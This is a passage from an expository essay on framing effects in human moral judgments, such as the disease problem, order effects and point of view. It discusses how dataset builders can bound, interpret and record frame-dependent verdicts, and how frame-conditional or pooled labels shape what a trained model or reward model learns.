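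The limits are much tighter when most people agree. Tversky and Kahneman also asked 150 people to make two decisions together. Of these, 84% preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of $1,000, and 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. From these two figures alone, we can calculate that between 71% and 84% made both choices. The true figure was 73%. Although these are two different decisions rather than two frames of one, they show why it is useful to record which answers came from the same person. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which offers the same chances of winning and losing but leaves a person $10 better off either way.

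Medical researchers have a similar problem, because a trial that gives a drug to one group and withholds it from another can't show directly how many patients the drug made worse. *What's the Harm?* (2022) calculates limits on this number separately for people with different characteristics, averages them, and proves that the resulting range is the narrowest the data allow. A builder who knows something about the judges can use the same method. Suppose half of them are older and choose the sure programme at rates of 0.95 and 0.15 under the two framings, and the younger half at 0.49 and 0.29. The overall shares are still 0.72 and 0.22, but at most 84% of judges can be switchers, instead of 94%.

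With graded answers, even more remains unknown. *Treatment Effects on Ordinal Outcomes* (2015) explains that randomised data fully determine the distribution of answers in each condition, but not how answers in one condition pair with answers in the other. On a seven-point scale, a judge can give 49 different pairs of answers to two framings, but the two frame-conditional labels contain only 14 shares, one for each answer under each framing.

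Recording more frames narrows the range of populations that could have produced the data, but does not always leave only one. Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025), in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, study products that a shop can highlight, and assume that highlighting can only make a product more attractive. In one example with two products, A and B, the share of customers choosing A is 40% when the shop highlights both, 70% when it highlights only A, 10% when it highlights only B and 60% when it highlights neither. The paper gives three different populations that fit these figures. In all three, 10% of customers always choose A and 30% always choose B, but the share who choose A except when the shop highlights only B is 20%, 25% or 30%, depending on the population.

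Separate shares can at least rule out some explanations of how people respond. In another of Cheung and Masatlioglu's examples, 70% of customers choose a product when the shop highlights nothing, 45% when it highlights either one of two rivals alone, and 10% when it highlights both. Customers who drift towards highlighted products in the way the paper assumes could not have produced these figures. Under its assumptions, anyone who leaves when both rivals are highlighted would also leave for at least one of them alone. Each rival alone draws away 25% of customers, so both together can draw away at most 50%, which would leave at least 20% still choosing the product. The average of the four shares could not reveal this mismatch.

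### What consistent judges favour

With a few assumptions, a builder can get considerably more out of frame-conditional labels. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, developed a method for cases where people choose between two options under two frames and the researcher sees each person choose only once. They applied it to workplace pensions, which more employees join when enrolment is the default. It has four core assumptions, stated here for the disease problem:

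- Frame separability: the programme that a judge prefers is the same under both wordings. This makes the frame irrelevant by assumption, so a builder needs a separate argument for it.
- Frame exogeneity: the wording that a judge reads is unrelated to how that judge would answer either version. Assigning wordings at random guarantees this.
- The consistency principle: a judge who would choose the same programme under both wordings prefers that programme.
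- Frame monotonicity: the wording pushes everyone it affects in the same direction. The "saved" wording may move judges towards the sure programme but never away from it.

The "die" wording pushes people towards the gamble, so by monotonicity the 22% who chose the sure programme under that wording would also have chosen it under "saved". They are consistent judges who prefer the sure programme. The 28% who chose the gamble under "saved", despite that wording's push towards the sure programme, would also have chosen the gamble under "die", so they are consistent judges who prefer the gamble. The two figures come from different groups of students, but exogeneity means that each applies to the whole population.

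So 22% + 28% = 50% of judges are consistent, and 0.22 / 0.50 = 44% of those favour the sure programme. In general,

share of consistent judges favouring the sure option = p_die / (p_die + 1 − p_saved)

where p_die and p_saved are the shares choosing the sure option under each wording.

The estimate of 44% is close to the pooled label of 0.47, but they treat judges who switch differently. Under monotonicity, every switcher chooses the sure programme under one wording and the gamble under the other. An equal-weight average therefore counts each switcher as half a vote for each side: 0.5 × 0.44 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.47. Goldin and Reck point out that showing each of two wordings to half the voters in a referendum pulls the result towards 50% in this way, which could matter if the proposal needs more than a simple majority.

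The effect is larger in their pension data. At the firm they studied, 49.1% of employees joined the plan when they had to opt in, and 85.9% when they had to opt out. By the same formula, 63.2% of employees are consistent, and 77.7% of those want to be in the plan. The equal-weight average of the two enrollment rates is 67.5%. If the firm had required 70% support to adopt a policy, the figure for consistent employees would have met the threshold and the average would not.

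Goldin and Reck note that the analysis can stop here for anyone who thinks switchers have no preference worth counting. Otherwise, the switchers' preferences are still missing. In the disease problem, 22% of judges consistently prefer the sure programme. The 50% who switch might all prefer the gamble or all prefer the sure programme, so support for the sure programme across the whole population lies between 22% and 72%, which are the two frame-conditional labels.

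If switchers had the same preferences as everyone else, the figure for the whole population would be 44%. Goldin and Reck think this assumption will often fail, and it seems to fail for pensions, where groups of employees with more consistent choosers also showed more support for joining. When Goldin and Reck assumed only that switchers resemble consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race, they estimated that 70.9% of switchers want to join. A model in which people consider the alternative to the default only if enough is at stake for them gave 56.1%.

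Just knowing whether switchers are more or less keen on the sure programme than consistent judges are would narrow the range. Overall support lies between 22% and 44% if they are less keen, and between 44% and 72% if they are keener.

Goldin and Reck also suggest changing how easily a frame influences people without changing what they prefer, for instance by having some people memorise a ten-digit number before choosing. In their invented example, the two frames normally lead 40% and 65% of people to choose an option, so 75% choose consistently. Under better conditions the shares are 45% and 50%, so 95% choose consistently. Consistent supporters of the option rise from 40% to 45% of the population, so a quarter of the 20% who became consistent prefer it, compared with 53% of those who were consistent all along.

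This could work for moral verdicts if the builder found a suitable intervention. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments, asking people to reflect did not reduce the effect of wording, so it would not identify anyone. Extra time or attention might also change what people think about the case itself, and the method would then fail.

### If the frame pushes people in different directions

These calculations depend heavily on monotonicity, the assumption that no judge reverses the usual pattern by choosing the gamble under "saved" and the sure programme under "die". Goldin and Reck call people who do this frame-defiers. The method wrongly counts them as consistent, because they choose against the frame whichever wording they read. If defiers make up 5% of the population, we must subtract 5 percentage points from each of the two consistent groups, which leaves 17% who always favour the sure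 programme and 23% who always favour the gamble. Then 40% of judges are consistent, and 42.5% of those favour the sure programme. With 15% defiers, only 20% are consistent, and 35% of those favour it.

The estimate falls as defiers become more common, so 44% is an upper limit. Most consistent judges therefore prefer the gamble whether or not monotonicity holds. If defiers make up 22% of the population, the highest share possible given these figures, 6% of judges are consistent, and all of them choose the gamble.

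Without monotonicity, the range for the whole population becomes almost useless. In the column of the earlier table with the most switchers, only 6% of judges give the same answer twice. The other 94% might prefer either programme, so support for the sure programme could be anywhere from 0% to 94%. For the pension plan, the range widens from 49.1–85.9% to 35–100%.

Goldin and Reck conclude from this that a majority of people may prefer an option that most people reject under every frame. Suppose that 40% approve of an act under one wording and 45% under another. There might be nobody who approves under both, so that 40% approve only under the first, 45% only under the second, and 15% under neither. If everyone who switches approves on reflection and was misled by the wording under which they said no, then 85% really approve. Under each wording, the people it misleads and the 15% who never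 approve together form a majority. With monotonicity this can't happen, and the true share must lie between 40% and 45%.

An extreme case like this is unlikely, but recorded verdicts will almost certainly contain some defiance because of the noise floor. Judges who waver even when the question stays the same will sometimes go against a frame's usual direction by accident. A builder can look for stronger violations by comparing subgroups, since monotonicity is false if the wording moves any group the opposite way. In the pension data, enrolment was higher under the opt-out rule in every group that Goldin and Reck examined. This check can't prove monotonicity, because people who follow the frame may outnumber the defiers in a group.

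### Consistent judges who are wrong

Goldin and Reck define a preference by how far an option serves the chooser's own objectives. A moral verdict is about what someone ought to do, so the consistency principle needs more defence when a builder applies the method to morals. A judge who gives less weight to the lives of foreigners may oppose an expensive rescue abroad however the builder words it. Because the judge is consistent, the verdict counts as reliable under the method.

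Goldin and Reck discuss the same difficulty with choices about money. In one of their examples, people choose between a small sum now and a larger sum later, and one of the two is the default. Some people ignore the default but are too impatient by their own long-term standards. They take the small sum whichever option is the default, so they seem to have a settled preference when they are making the same mistake each time. Goldin and Reck's method recovers the choice people would make without the framing effect that the researcher has observed, but it does not remove any other bias.

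Some outside evidence suggested that consistent choices about pensions made sense. Employees could keep the employer's contributions only after two years, so people who expected to leave earlier had less reason to join. The groups with the least support for joining were the ones whose members tended to leave within two years. It is hard to think of a comparable check for a moral verdict, because no later event shows whether the judge was right.

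Consistency may also reflect strong feeling more than good judgment. In the model where people look past the default only when enough is at stake, the consistent choosers are those who care most about the outcome. If moral judges behave similarly, a label based on consistent judges gives the most weight to people with firm convictions, including those who apply one rule to every case without considering the details. People who see merit in both sides of a dilemma may be more easily swayed by wording, and the method would leave them out.

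Finally, a judge counts as consistent only across the framings that the builder tested. A judge who gives the same verdict whether the outcomes are described as lives saved or as deaths may still change it after reading another case first. Testing more types of framing can only reduce the number of consistent judges, so a builder who tests many may end up with a label that represents very few people.

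## Deciding which framings may change a verdict

A frame-conditional label records that people's verdicts vary with the framing, not whether they should. To decide that, a builder has to look at reasons as well as verdicts.

The usual argument for averaging the framings goes like this:

1. The two descriptions state the same facts.
2. The same facts call for the same verdict.
3. So if a judge's verdict changes with the description, one of the two verdicts is wrong.
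4. Averaging over the descriptions removes the error.

Pooling relies on what decision theorists call description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions of an option should lead to the same choice. Many decision theorists regard this principle as beyond dispute. The argument for pooling is fairly strong for some framings and weak for others, so it can't justify pooling verdicts across all framings.

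### Do the descriptions state the same facts?

The statements "85% of patients survive this treatment" and "15% of patients die" are equivalent. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, argue that a listener can still learn different things from them, because speakers don't choose between them at random, and the choice "leaks" information that isn't in either statement. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full. Similarly, a doctor who mentions the 85% who survive probably thinks the treatment does well compared with the usual one.

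In *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) proposed a stricter test than logical equivalence. Two frames are information-equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice of frame.

McKenzie and colleagues describe an experiment that separates the effect of a frame's wording from the effect of what people infer from it. Some participants read that a basketball player "made 40% of shots" and others that he "missed 60%", and those who read "made" valued him more. A second set guessed how well a typical player shoots, and they guessed lower after reading "made". A third set read the full record, 40% made and 60% missed, alongside one of those guesses. They valued the player more when the guess came from someone who had read "made", so the inference was enough to reproduce the effect even though nobody had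 framed the record for them. People who knew a lot about basketball, and presumably had less need to guess, showed a much smaller effect for the player but the usual effect on a medical question.

The older explanation, as Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) summarise it, is that a word like "lean" evokes more positive associations than "fat", which would be a poor reason to change a verdict. If people instead draw inferences from a speaker's choice of words, they should pay less attention to the wording when they can't trust the speaker. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025) tested this in six experiments with 1,211 participants, reported in *From preference shifts to information leaks*. Framing effects were consistently smaller when the speaker was competing with the listener. Limiting the speaker's freedom to choose the words only sometimes reduced the effect.

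In the builder's data, a computer picks the wording at random, so the wording carries no information about the treatment. Judges who take it as a hint, as they sensibly would in ordinary life, are mistaken. But a person who later asks the trained model about a treatment with a 15% death rate may have chosen those words for a reason.

The solution is to add the missing information to the case. If it matters how the treatment compares with others, both versions can give its 85% survival rate and the 70% rate for the usual treatment. If the verdicts then agree, a missing fact caused the framing effect. If they still differ, this inference doesn't explain why.

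Leakage does not obviously explain the disease problem. Both programmes get the same kind of wording, so "saved" would have to convey something that favours the sure programme over the gamble, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established what that would be. They also discuss Kühberger's finding that the effect disappeared when the sure option was described completely ("200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved"). But DeKay more recently found that such effects persist when the descriptions are matched and complete. It is therefore fairly safe to claim that the two descriptions in the disease problem state the same facts, at least if the builder writes "exactly 200".

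#### Earlier cases as evidence

It is less clear that order should make no difference to a verdict. Everyone reads the same text for the second case, but judges who reach it second have read something that the others haven't. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, examine the argument that intuitive judgments are unreliable because they depend on order, and find its central principle ambiguous. On one reading, experiments support the factual claim that these judgments depend on order, but the principle is false. On the other, the experimental support is weak, and the principle would also count against deliberate reasoning, testimony, memory and perception, since order affects all of them.

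A builder can also distinguish between changing one's mind because of new material and being influenced by the order it came in. A juror who has heard the prosecution should often think differently after hearing the defence. It is more worrying if two jurors who have heard both sides disagree only because they heard them in opposite orders.

Troop and Lagnado's court experiment can't separate the effect of sequence from the effect of having read or judged the other case, because only the judges who reached the multiple sclerosis application second had already read the depression one. The builder could have new judges read both applications, in random order, before ruling on either. If the judges' verdicts are the same in both orders, sequence alone probably has little influence, and the original gap came from having read or judged the other case. If the verdicts differ, sequence matters even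 when everybody has read the same material.

Even a clear result would not show whether the earlier case *should* have changed anyone's mind. Troop and Lagnado offer two explanations, a new insight and a wish to look consistent, and both would remain possible. The builder therefore still has to say what the judges could have learned.

#### Different words, different questions

Some apparent framing effects arise because the judges are answering different questions. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) surveys the evidence, including an experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello. When the switch case came first, 94% of participants called diverting the trolley morally acceptable and 34% called it morally obligatory. These results don't conflict, because an act can be acceptable without being obligatory. Averaging the two figures would give 64%, which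 measures neither judgment.

The four words that O'Hara and colleagues compared need the same care. Someone who makes an honest mistake can do something wrong without being blameworthy, and "forbidden" may make people think of a rule. A builder who uses several of these words should treat each as a separate question unless there is evidence that judges use them interchangeably in the cases at hand.

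Demaree-Cotton also leaves the disease problem out of the survey, because Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose a programme rather than judge whether choosing it was morally right. Questions about choices and preferences seem to produce larger framing effects than questions about moral beliefs. A builder can easily ask both. If the choice changes with the wording but the moral judgment doesn't, the choice data are a poor source of moral labels.

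### Do the same facts call for the same verdict?

This premise has to apply to one judge at a time. A judge who has settled the facts should not change their own verdict when only the description changes. If the premise required all judges to reach the same verdict, it would count against every soft label, including the one for the invented case where 47% choose the sure option under both wordings.

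Even the narrower claim assumes that the judge's values pick out one option. Economists call this assumption completeness, meaning that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. McKenzie and colleagues argue that rational people needn't have such precise values. Their example is about items with two attributes, but it works equally well for moral choices. Suppose a judge thinks saving one life matters as much as preventing somewhere between two and three cases of blindness, and has no more exact view.

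| Programme | Lives saved | Cases of blindness prevented |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 |
| B | 80 | 120 |
| C | 80 | 150 |

A saves 20 more lives than B or C, and the judge values those 20 lives as much as preventing 40 to 60 cases of blindness. B prevents only 20 more cases than A, so A is clearly better than B. C prevents 50 more cases than A, which is inside the range, so the judge has no ranking of A and C. This differs from indifference. An indifferent judge would prefer A if it prevented one more case of blindness, but this judge would still have no ranking, because 49 is also inside the range.

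If this judge picks A under one wording and C under another, neither choice is a mistake by the judge's own standards, but picking B over A would be a mistake under any wording.

In the short commentary *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, Sher and McKenzie distinguish this kind of imprecision from a conflict between values. They borrow Sartre's example of a young man who feels he must both look after his mother and leave to fight the Nazis. He accepts both duties but no higher principle that ranks them. The disease problem may involve a similar conflict. One reasonable goal is to guarantee that some people survive, and another is to keep open the chance that everyone does. If "saved" brings to mind the guarantee and "die" the chance, people could choose differently without misunderstanding anything.

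This is a good objection to calling every framing effect an error, but it doesn't show that wording is a *reason* to choose one programme over the other. If both programmes are acceptable, the judge may choose either, and the wording just happens to determine which. A builder could accept this and still not want a model to recommend the sure programme to one town and the gamble to another because their officials phrased the same request differently.

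Sher and McKenzie call framing effects from imprecise values neither good nor bad in one-off choices, but say that subtler issues arise when people choose repeatedly. Tversky and Kahneman's two decisions about money show why, because most people made a pair of choices that left them $10 worse off than the opposite pair would have. A model answers the same kind of question many times, so its choices can together produce a worse result even when each one is defensible.

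A builder can look for incomplete values by adding the answer "either programme would be acceptable". Some judges will choose it because they are exactly indifferent. The gamble saves 200 people on average, so anyone who cares only about the expected number of survivors will be indifferent between the programmes. The builder can then raise the number saved for certain from 200 to 201. Indifferent judges should now choose the sure programme, while those whose values don't rank the two will probably still accept either.

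#### Bermúdez's case for rational framing effects

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez makes the more ambitious claim that a person can rationally value one act differently under two descriptions while knowing that they describe the same act. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail for Troy. Agamemnon would rather follow the goddess Artemis's will than fail his ships and people, but he would rather fail them than murder his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will means killing her. Bermúdez thinks these preferences can be rational because each description brings out a real reason, and someone facing a complicated decision should be able to see it from both sides.

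One reply is that the descriptions are then part of what Agamemnon is choosing. The act both obeys a goddess and kills his child, and a full statement of the case would include both facts, leaving no difference in framing to defend. Bermúdez would resist this, because he holds that people never choose between bare outcomes, only between outcomes seen in a particular way. But a builder doesn't have to settle the dispute. If a description brings out a real reason, the builder can write that reason into every version of the case, as part of x in p(v | x, f), and then check whether the frame f still affects the verdict.

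Bermúdez's argument also requires the person to be aware of both descriptions. A judge who reads only "400 will die" sees the case from only one side. As McKenzie and colleagues point out, Bermúdez does not use his theory to explain simple effects like the one in the disease problem. His view gives a builder more reason to value verdicts from judges who have considered both versions than to defend a difference between the verdicts of two groups who each saw only one.

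#### Asking the judges

Another option, which Kahneman and Tversky eventually favored, is to let judges consider both versions and decide for themselves whether the differences justify different choices. Kahneman and Tversky also thought that people who switch generally wish they were consistent, but McKenzie and colleagues found only anecdotes to support this. In two experiments by Frisch, 69% and 47% of the people who switched on the disease problem later said that both versions should be treated the same.

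McKenzie and colleagues gave people both wordings of a slightly modified disease problem, and about a fifth switched their answers. They then asked everyone to rate how reasonable it was to answer the two versions differently, on a scale from −3 to 3. Ratings averaged 0.4 overall, 1.3 among those who had switched and 0.1 among the rest. Reading an argument on each side made almost no difference. The results cover only the 53% of participants who passed a fairly hard comprehension question, and people who have just switched have an obvious motive for calling switching reasonable. Still, a builder can't assume that judges would want their framing effects removed.

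Changing a verdict with the framing isn't legitimate just because most judges favour it. They may think that a doctor's wording is a useful hint, which could be true when real doctors speak but not in the dataset. The dataset's builder should ask the judges for their reasons and check them.

#### Reasons that depend on who is acting

Point of view seems to raise a special difficulty because some moral reasons apply only to particular people. A mother has a reason to save her own child that a stranger lacks, and someone who has made a promise has a reason to keep it. "Should you do it?" and "Should John do it?" may therefore seem to deserve different answers, even in the same case.

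But these reasons depend on who is acting, not on who is judging. If John is the child's father, he has a father's reason to act, and a reader can recognise that reason without being the father. In the ordinary switch case, neither "you" nor John has any connection with the people on the track, so replacing "you" with "John" does not add or remove such a reason.

Demaree-Cotton has a better argument for allowing a difference. Readers who imagine themselves at the switch know a lot about their own motives, abilities and likely feelings afterwards, but almost nothing about John's. Some of this could affect whether the act is right, for example if a reader doubts that they could carry it out. The two versions would then differ in their facts.

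The alternative is Nadelhoffer and Feltz's actor–observer bias, in which people hold themselves to a different standard for no good reason. A study by Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich, which Demaree-Cotton includes in the survey, makes it hard to treat all such differences as insight. Participants read a story in which either "you" or "Jim" can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. Among non-philosophers, 19% thought that "you" would be obliged to shoot, and 53% thought that "Jim" would be. Among philosophers, the figures were 36% and 9%. If "you" gave readers relevant information about the person acting, one might expect it to move both groups in the same direction. Horvath and Wiegmann's larger study suggests that there may be no general effect to explain.

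The builder can deal with both possibilities by stating the agent's abilities and relationships in each version. Any remaining difference in verdict is then much harder to justify.

### Is the difference an error, and does averaging remove it?

If the facts are the same and call for the same verdict, a judge who answers yes under one framing and no under another must be wrong once. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong builds on this to argue that if moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in many circumstances, they are unreliable in those circumstances. Since we ought to know this, he argues, we shouldn't trust them without support from other beliefs.

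Demaree-Cotton replies that we need to know how likely a judge is to have given a different verdict under the other frame, not just that framing effects exist. In one of the surveyed studies, by Haidt and Baron, Nick lies about a defect to sell his car. Of the participants who read the version with a stranger first, 88% rated lying to a friend as worse than lying to a stranger, compared with 66% of those who read the friend version first. Demaree-Cotton concludes from the difference that there is a 22% chance that order determined a participant's verdict. Across the survey, the average chance that a verdict would have stayed the same was about 80%, which Demaree-Cotton considers high enough for provisional trust.

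McDonald and colleagues' criticism of this kind of subtraction applies here, because the share of judges who would switch verdicts could be anywhere from 22% to 46%. But someone who switches is wrong under only one of the two frames, so if judges meet each frame equally often, switching accounts for errors in 11% to 23% of verdicts. That is well below the 45% chance of error that Sinnott-Armstrong gives as an example of too much.

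Demaree-Cotton also considers what happens if several frames influence the same judgment. If three frames each had an independent 20% chance of determining the verdict, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. When Demaree-Cotton wrote, no one knew whether frames combine like this, and the single-frame studies cannot show whether they do.

For a builder, the direction of the errors matters as much as their number. Let p* be the share of judges who would approve of an act if the framing had no influence on them, and let b_f be the amount by which frame f raises or lowers that share. The share approving under frame f is then p* + b_f, and the pooled label is

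p* + Σ_f w_f · b_f

The pooled average equals p* only if the weighted biases add up to zero. Suppose that 60% would approve without any influence from framing, and that one wording leaves this unchanged while another lowers it to 30%. The equal-weight average is 45%, so pooling replaces a correct label with a wrong one and turns majority approval into majority disapproval. If the wordings instead lowered approval to 50% and 30%, both labels would be wrong, and so would their average of 40%.

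The order effect on Schwitzgebel and Cushman's switch case is an example of this problem. Averaging the ratings from the two orders, 3.2 and 4.2, gives 3.7. That average is half a point too harsh if reading about pushing or dropping someone first distorted the academics' judgment, and half a point too lenient if it helped them see something they had missed.

Averaging can still be a sensible hedge when nobody knows which frame misleads people. In the example with 60% and 30%, a builder who picked one wording at random would be off by either 0 or 30 points, while the average is always off by 15. Averaging avoids the worst outcome and halves the expected squared error, from 450 to 225. But a builder should not describe the average as the verdict people would give if framing had no effect.

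### Do judgments about reasons change too?

One might hope that framing changes people's overall verdicts but not their views about what matters in a case. They could agree under every wording that a death counts against an act, even if the wording changes how much weight they give it. If so, a builder could use those views to decide which framings are relevant.

Andow tested this in a series of experiments. In the first, 199 people read about either the switch case or a case where a button moves a bystander into the trolley's path. The person at the button was either "you" or Abigail. Andow asked whether the bystander's death counted against pushing the button and whether saving five people counted in favour, rather than whether pushing it was permissible. The answers showed no sign of depending on point of view, and a second experiment with 204 people gave the same result.

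In the disease experiment, 66% of people who read the "saved" wording chose the sure programme, compared with 20% of those who read the "die" wording. Their views about reasons differed much less. The wording clearly affected only one of the four considerations Andow asked about, the loss of 400 people under the sure programme. When this was worded as "not being saved", 74% thought it counted against the programme, compared with 92% when it was worded as "dying". Support for the other three was 84% or higher under both wordings.

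The results for order are less reassuring. In the last experiment, 93% of people who saw the switch case first agreed that saving five lives was at least one moral reason to divert the trolley, compared with 75% of those who first read about someone pushing a bystander off a bridge. The shares who agreed that the bystander's death was a reason against were 90% and 78%. The 18-point gap is close to the average in Demaree-Cotton's survey of moral verdicts, although Andow describes the framing effects across the series as minor. Judgments about reasons seem fairly stable when the point of view changes and mostly stable when the wording changes, but not when the order changes.

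A bigger limitation is that many participants rejected reasons that look obvious. In the first experiment, about 25% did not agree that causing an innocent person's death counted against pushing the button. Across all the experiments, disagreement with such statements ranged from about 6% to 40%. Some participants may have answered a different question, such as whether the act was permissible overall. Rephrasing the statement as "at least one moral reason" reduced disagreement to roughly 15%. Even then, up to a quarter of participants accepted a reason in one trolley case and rejected it in another with the same feature.

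A builder should therefore use these answers to find out what a frame changes, rather than convert them directly into a rule about relevance. If the same considerations matter to judges under both frames and only the verdict changes, the frame has probably changed how they weigh those considerations. If a consideration gains support under one frame, as the 400 deaths did, the builder should check that both versions state it equally clearly.

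### Making and recording a relevance decision

A relevance decision is a recorded answer to the question of whether a particular difference in framing may properly change the verdict. It later tells the builder which frames the training target should treat alike. To make one, the builder can work through these steps for each pair of versions:

1. Write down exactly what differs between them.
2. Check that they ask the same question. If they don't, store the answers as verdicts on separate questions.
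3. Ask what a judge could learn about the case from the difference. If there is something to learn, state it in both versions and collect new verdicts.
4. Try to complete the sentence "This difference may change the verdict because…" with a moral reason. If the reason is a feature of the act or the person acting, it belongs in the facts of both versions.
5. Answer yes, no or undecided, and record the reason, the cases that the answer covers and the evidence that would change it.

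Some differences in framing should still be allowed to change a verdict, because the builder can't always write the information they carry into both versions. An earlier case may improve a judge's understanding in a way that no short summary can, and a user's choice of words may be a real hint about circumstances the user doesn't mention.

At least two people should decide separately whether a framing may change the verdict, before they see which way the verdicts moved. Otherwise they can too easily find a reason for whichever result they prefer. If they disagree, they should record "undecided" and give both reasons. The decision should be stored separately from the verdicts, so that someone who rejects it later can make a different one from the same data.

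Here is how the record might look for three of the examples used so far:

| | Disease problem | Court applications | Switch case |
|---|---|---|---|
| What differs | "200 will be saved" or "400 will die" | The depression case comes after or before the multiple sclerosis case | "You" or "John" is at the switch |
| Best reason to let it matter | Each wording brings a different goal to mind | The earlier case may reveal something relevant | Readers know more about themselves than about John |
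| Next check | State both exact numbers in each version and allow "either is acceptable" | Have judges read both cases before ruling on either | Give "you" and John the same abilities and no ties to anyone on the track |
| Decision | No | Undecided | No |

The "no" for the disease problem doesn't mean that one programme is correct. Guaranteeing some survivors and keeping open the chance of saving everyone are both reasonable goals, but people can pursue either goal under either wording. If many judges say that either programme is acceptable, the builder should record that answer as a verdict instead of forcing a choice between the two. The builder would have reason to reopen the decision if evidence showed that people learn something true about the sure programme from the word "saved" that they don't learn about the gamble.

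For the court applications, the builder should keep the verdicts from the two orders separate until the difference between them is better explained. Suppose judges who read both cases before deciding give similar verdicts in either order, and explain that the depression case made them think about whether a patient can freely consent while seriously ill. The builder could then add a question about consent to the multiple sclerosis case and test it on its own. If the judges can only say they wanted to treat the two patients alike, the decision depends on whether the patients are alike in the ways that matter.

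The decision for the switch case covers strangers who are equally able to act. It would also cover a pair of versions in which John is the father of someone on the track and "you" are asked to imagine being the father, as long as both describe the same relationship. It would not cover a pair in which "you" are the mother of someone on the track and John is a passer-by, because those versions differ in their facts.

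## What a model learns from each kind of label

A relevance decision affects a model only once the builder turns it into training examples. The builder chooses whether each example's label is frame-conditional or pooled, and whether the text the model reads includes the frame. These two choices give four cases, and a short calculation shows what the model learns in each.

### The four cases

Suppose that a dataset presents one moral case in several frames. Let d_f be the share of the training examples that come from frame f, t_f the label on those examples, and q_f the model's output for them. The average training score is

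L = Σ_f d_f · H(t_f, q_f)

where H is the cross-entropy and lower is better. If the frame is visible in the input, the model can give a different output for each frame, so training can lower each term of the sum separately. Cross-entropy is lowest where the output equals the label, so every q_f moves to its own t_f.

If the frame is absent, the model reads the same text every time and has to give one output, q, for all frames. Cross-entropy is a sum of −log q(v) terms weighted by the label's shares, so scoring q against each label and averaging the scores gives the same result as averaging the labels first:

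Σ_f d_f · H(t_f, q) = H(Σ_f d_f · t_f, q)

The lowest score is therefore at q = Σ_f d_f · t_f, the average label. For the disease problem, with both wordings equally common and equally weighted, a model ends up giving the sure programme these probabilities:

| | Frame-conditional labels | Pooled label |
|---|---|---|
| Frame visible | 0.72 for "saved", 0.22 for "die" | 0.47 for both |
| Frame absent | 0.47 | 0.47 |

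When the model can see the framing, separate labels for each framing teach it to reproduce the framing effect. A pooled label teaches it to give the same answer to both wordings, because doing so gets the best score. Separate labels teach this too when they are the same for both wordings, as in the invented example, where both are 0.47.

When the frame is absent, the two kinds of label lead to the same answer here, but not always. If 90% of the examples use the "saved" wording, training on frame-conditional labels leads to 0.67, because the frequencies d_f act as the frame weights. Counting all the votes together also gives a pooled label of 0.67. To get 0.47 from the same data, a builder must set the weights w_f deliberately and calculate the pooled label from them.

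The model that learned 0.47 for both wordings predicts people's answers less well than the model that learned 0.72 for "saved" and 0.22 for "die". Its extra loss is 0.185 bits on readers of "saved" and 0.194 on readers of "die", an average of 0.19, which is the mutual information calculated earlier. But the second model has an average extra loss of 0.21 bits if the builder scores it against the pooled label. Each model does worse when scored against the other's labels, so the builder can't decide which labels to use by comparing losses.

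#### Which frames a model can see

Wording and point of view are part of the text, so they are in the model's input unless the builder rewrites every version into one neutral summary. But the text of the multiple sclerosis application is the same whether a judge read it first or second, so a dataset that stores only this text doesn't record the order. In Troop and Lagnado's experiment, 100 of the 199 participants granted that application, so a model trained on the text alone would learn a probability of about 50%, even though the shares were 62% in one order and 39% in the other. To include the order, the builder has to add the earlier case to the input.

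A builder can therefore end up with frame-conditional training for wording and pooled training for order in the same dataset, without having decided on either. (It is also possible to give the model frame information only during training, an option that belongs with the mixed schemes in the next section.)

#### Where real training departs from the calculation

The calculation assumes a flexible model and exact labels. Real labels come from samples, and a model that fits noisy frame-conditional labels perfectly will learn chance differences between wordings as if they were framing effects. A model that can't memorise every case makes this mistake less, because it has to learn the effect of the "saved" wording across many cases, and the chance differences partly cancel out.

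### Frame-conditional labels that nobody intended

Training falls into one of the four cases even if the builder has never considered framing. For example, a model trained on a dataset from r/AmItheAsshole is given the poster's account of a quarrel and learns the verdict on that account, which is frame-conditional training with one frame per quarrel.

The other party's account contributes nothing to the training score, so the model's verdict on it will depend on patterns from other posts, such as how people who turn out to be in the right usually describe themselves. That verdict may not match the one on the poster's version. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* reports that changing the point of view reversed 21% to 27% of models' verdicts, roughly twice the rate for edits meant to push the model towards blaming the poster (10% to 12%) or excusing them (9% to 11%).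 These figures show that a model's verdict on one telling is an unreliable guide to its verdict on another, but they don't show that such datasets cause the problem, because general-purpose models learn from far more than one forum.

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) warn of a similar problem in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. When raters compare two replies to an underspecified request, they have to fill in the missing context themselves, and training may then build their assumptions into the model.

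A forum dataset has verdicts only on the poster's version of each quarrel, so verdicts on the other party's version must come from new judges who read it. If someone wrote that version and copied the existing label onto it, a model would learn to give the same verdict for both versions, but it would be the verdict that the poster's telling produced.

### When people compare answers instead of giving verdicts

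Developers often train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater sees two replies to the same request and picks the better one. A reward model learns from many such choices to give each reply a score, and developers then train the chat model to produce replies with high scores.

The usual method assumes that each reply a has a single score u(a), and that the chance of a rater choosing a over b is

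P(a beats b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to best fit the raters' choices. If raters choose differently depending on the frame, and the model's input doesn't include the frame, no single score fits all their choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for information that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Their examples include a rater's identity, mood-like noise and the criterion the rater applied. An unrecorded frame also fits this definition.

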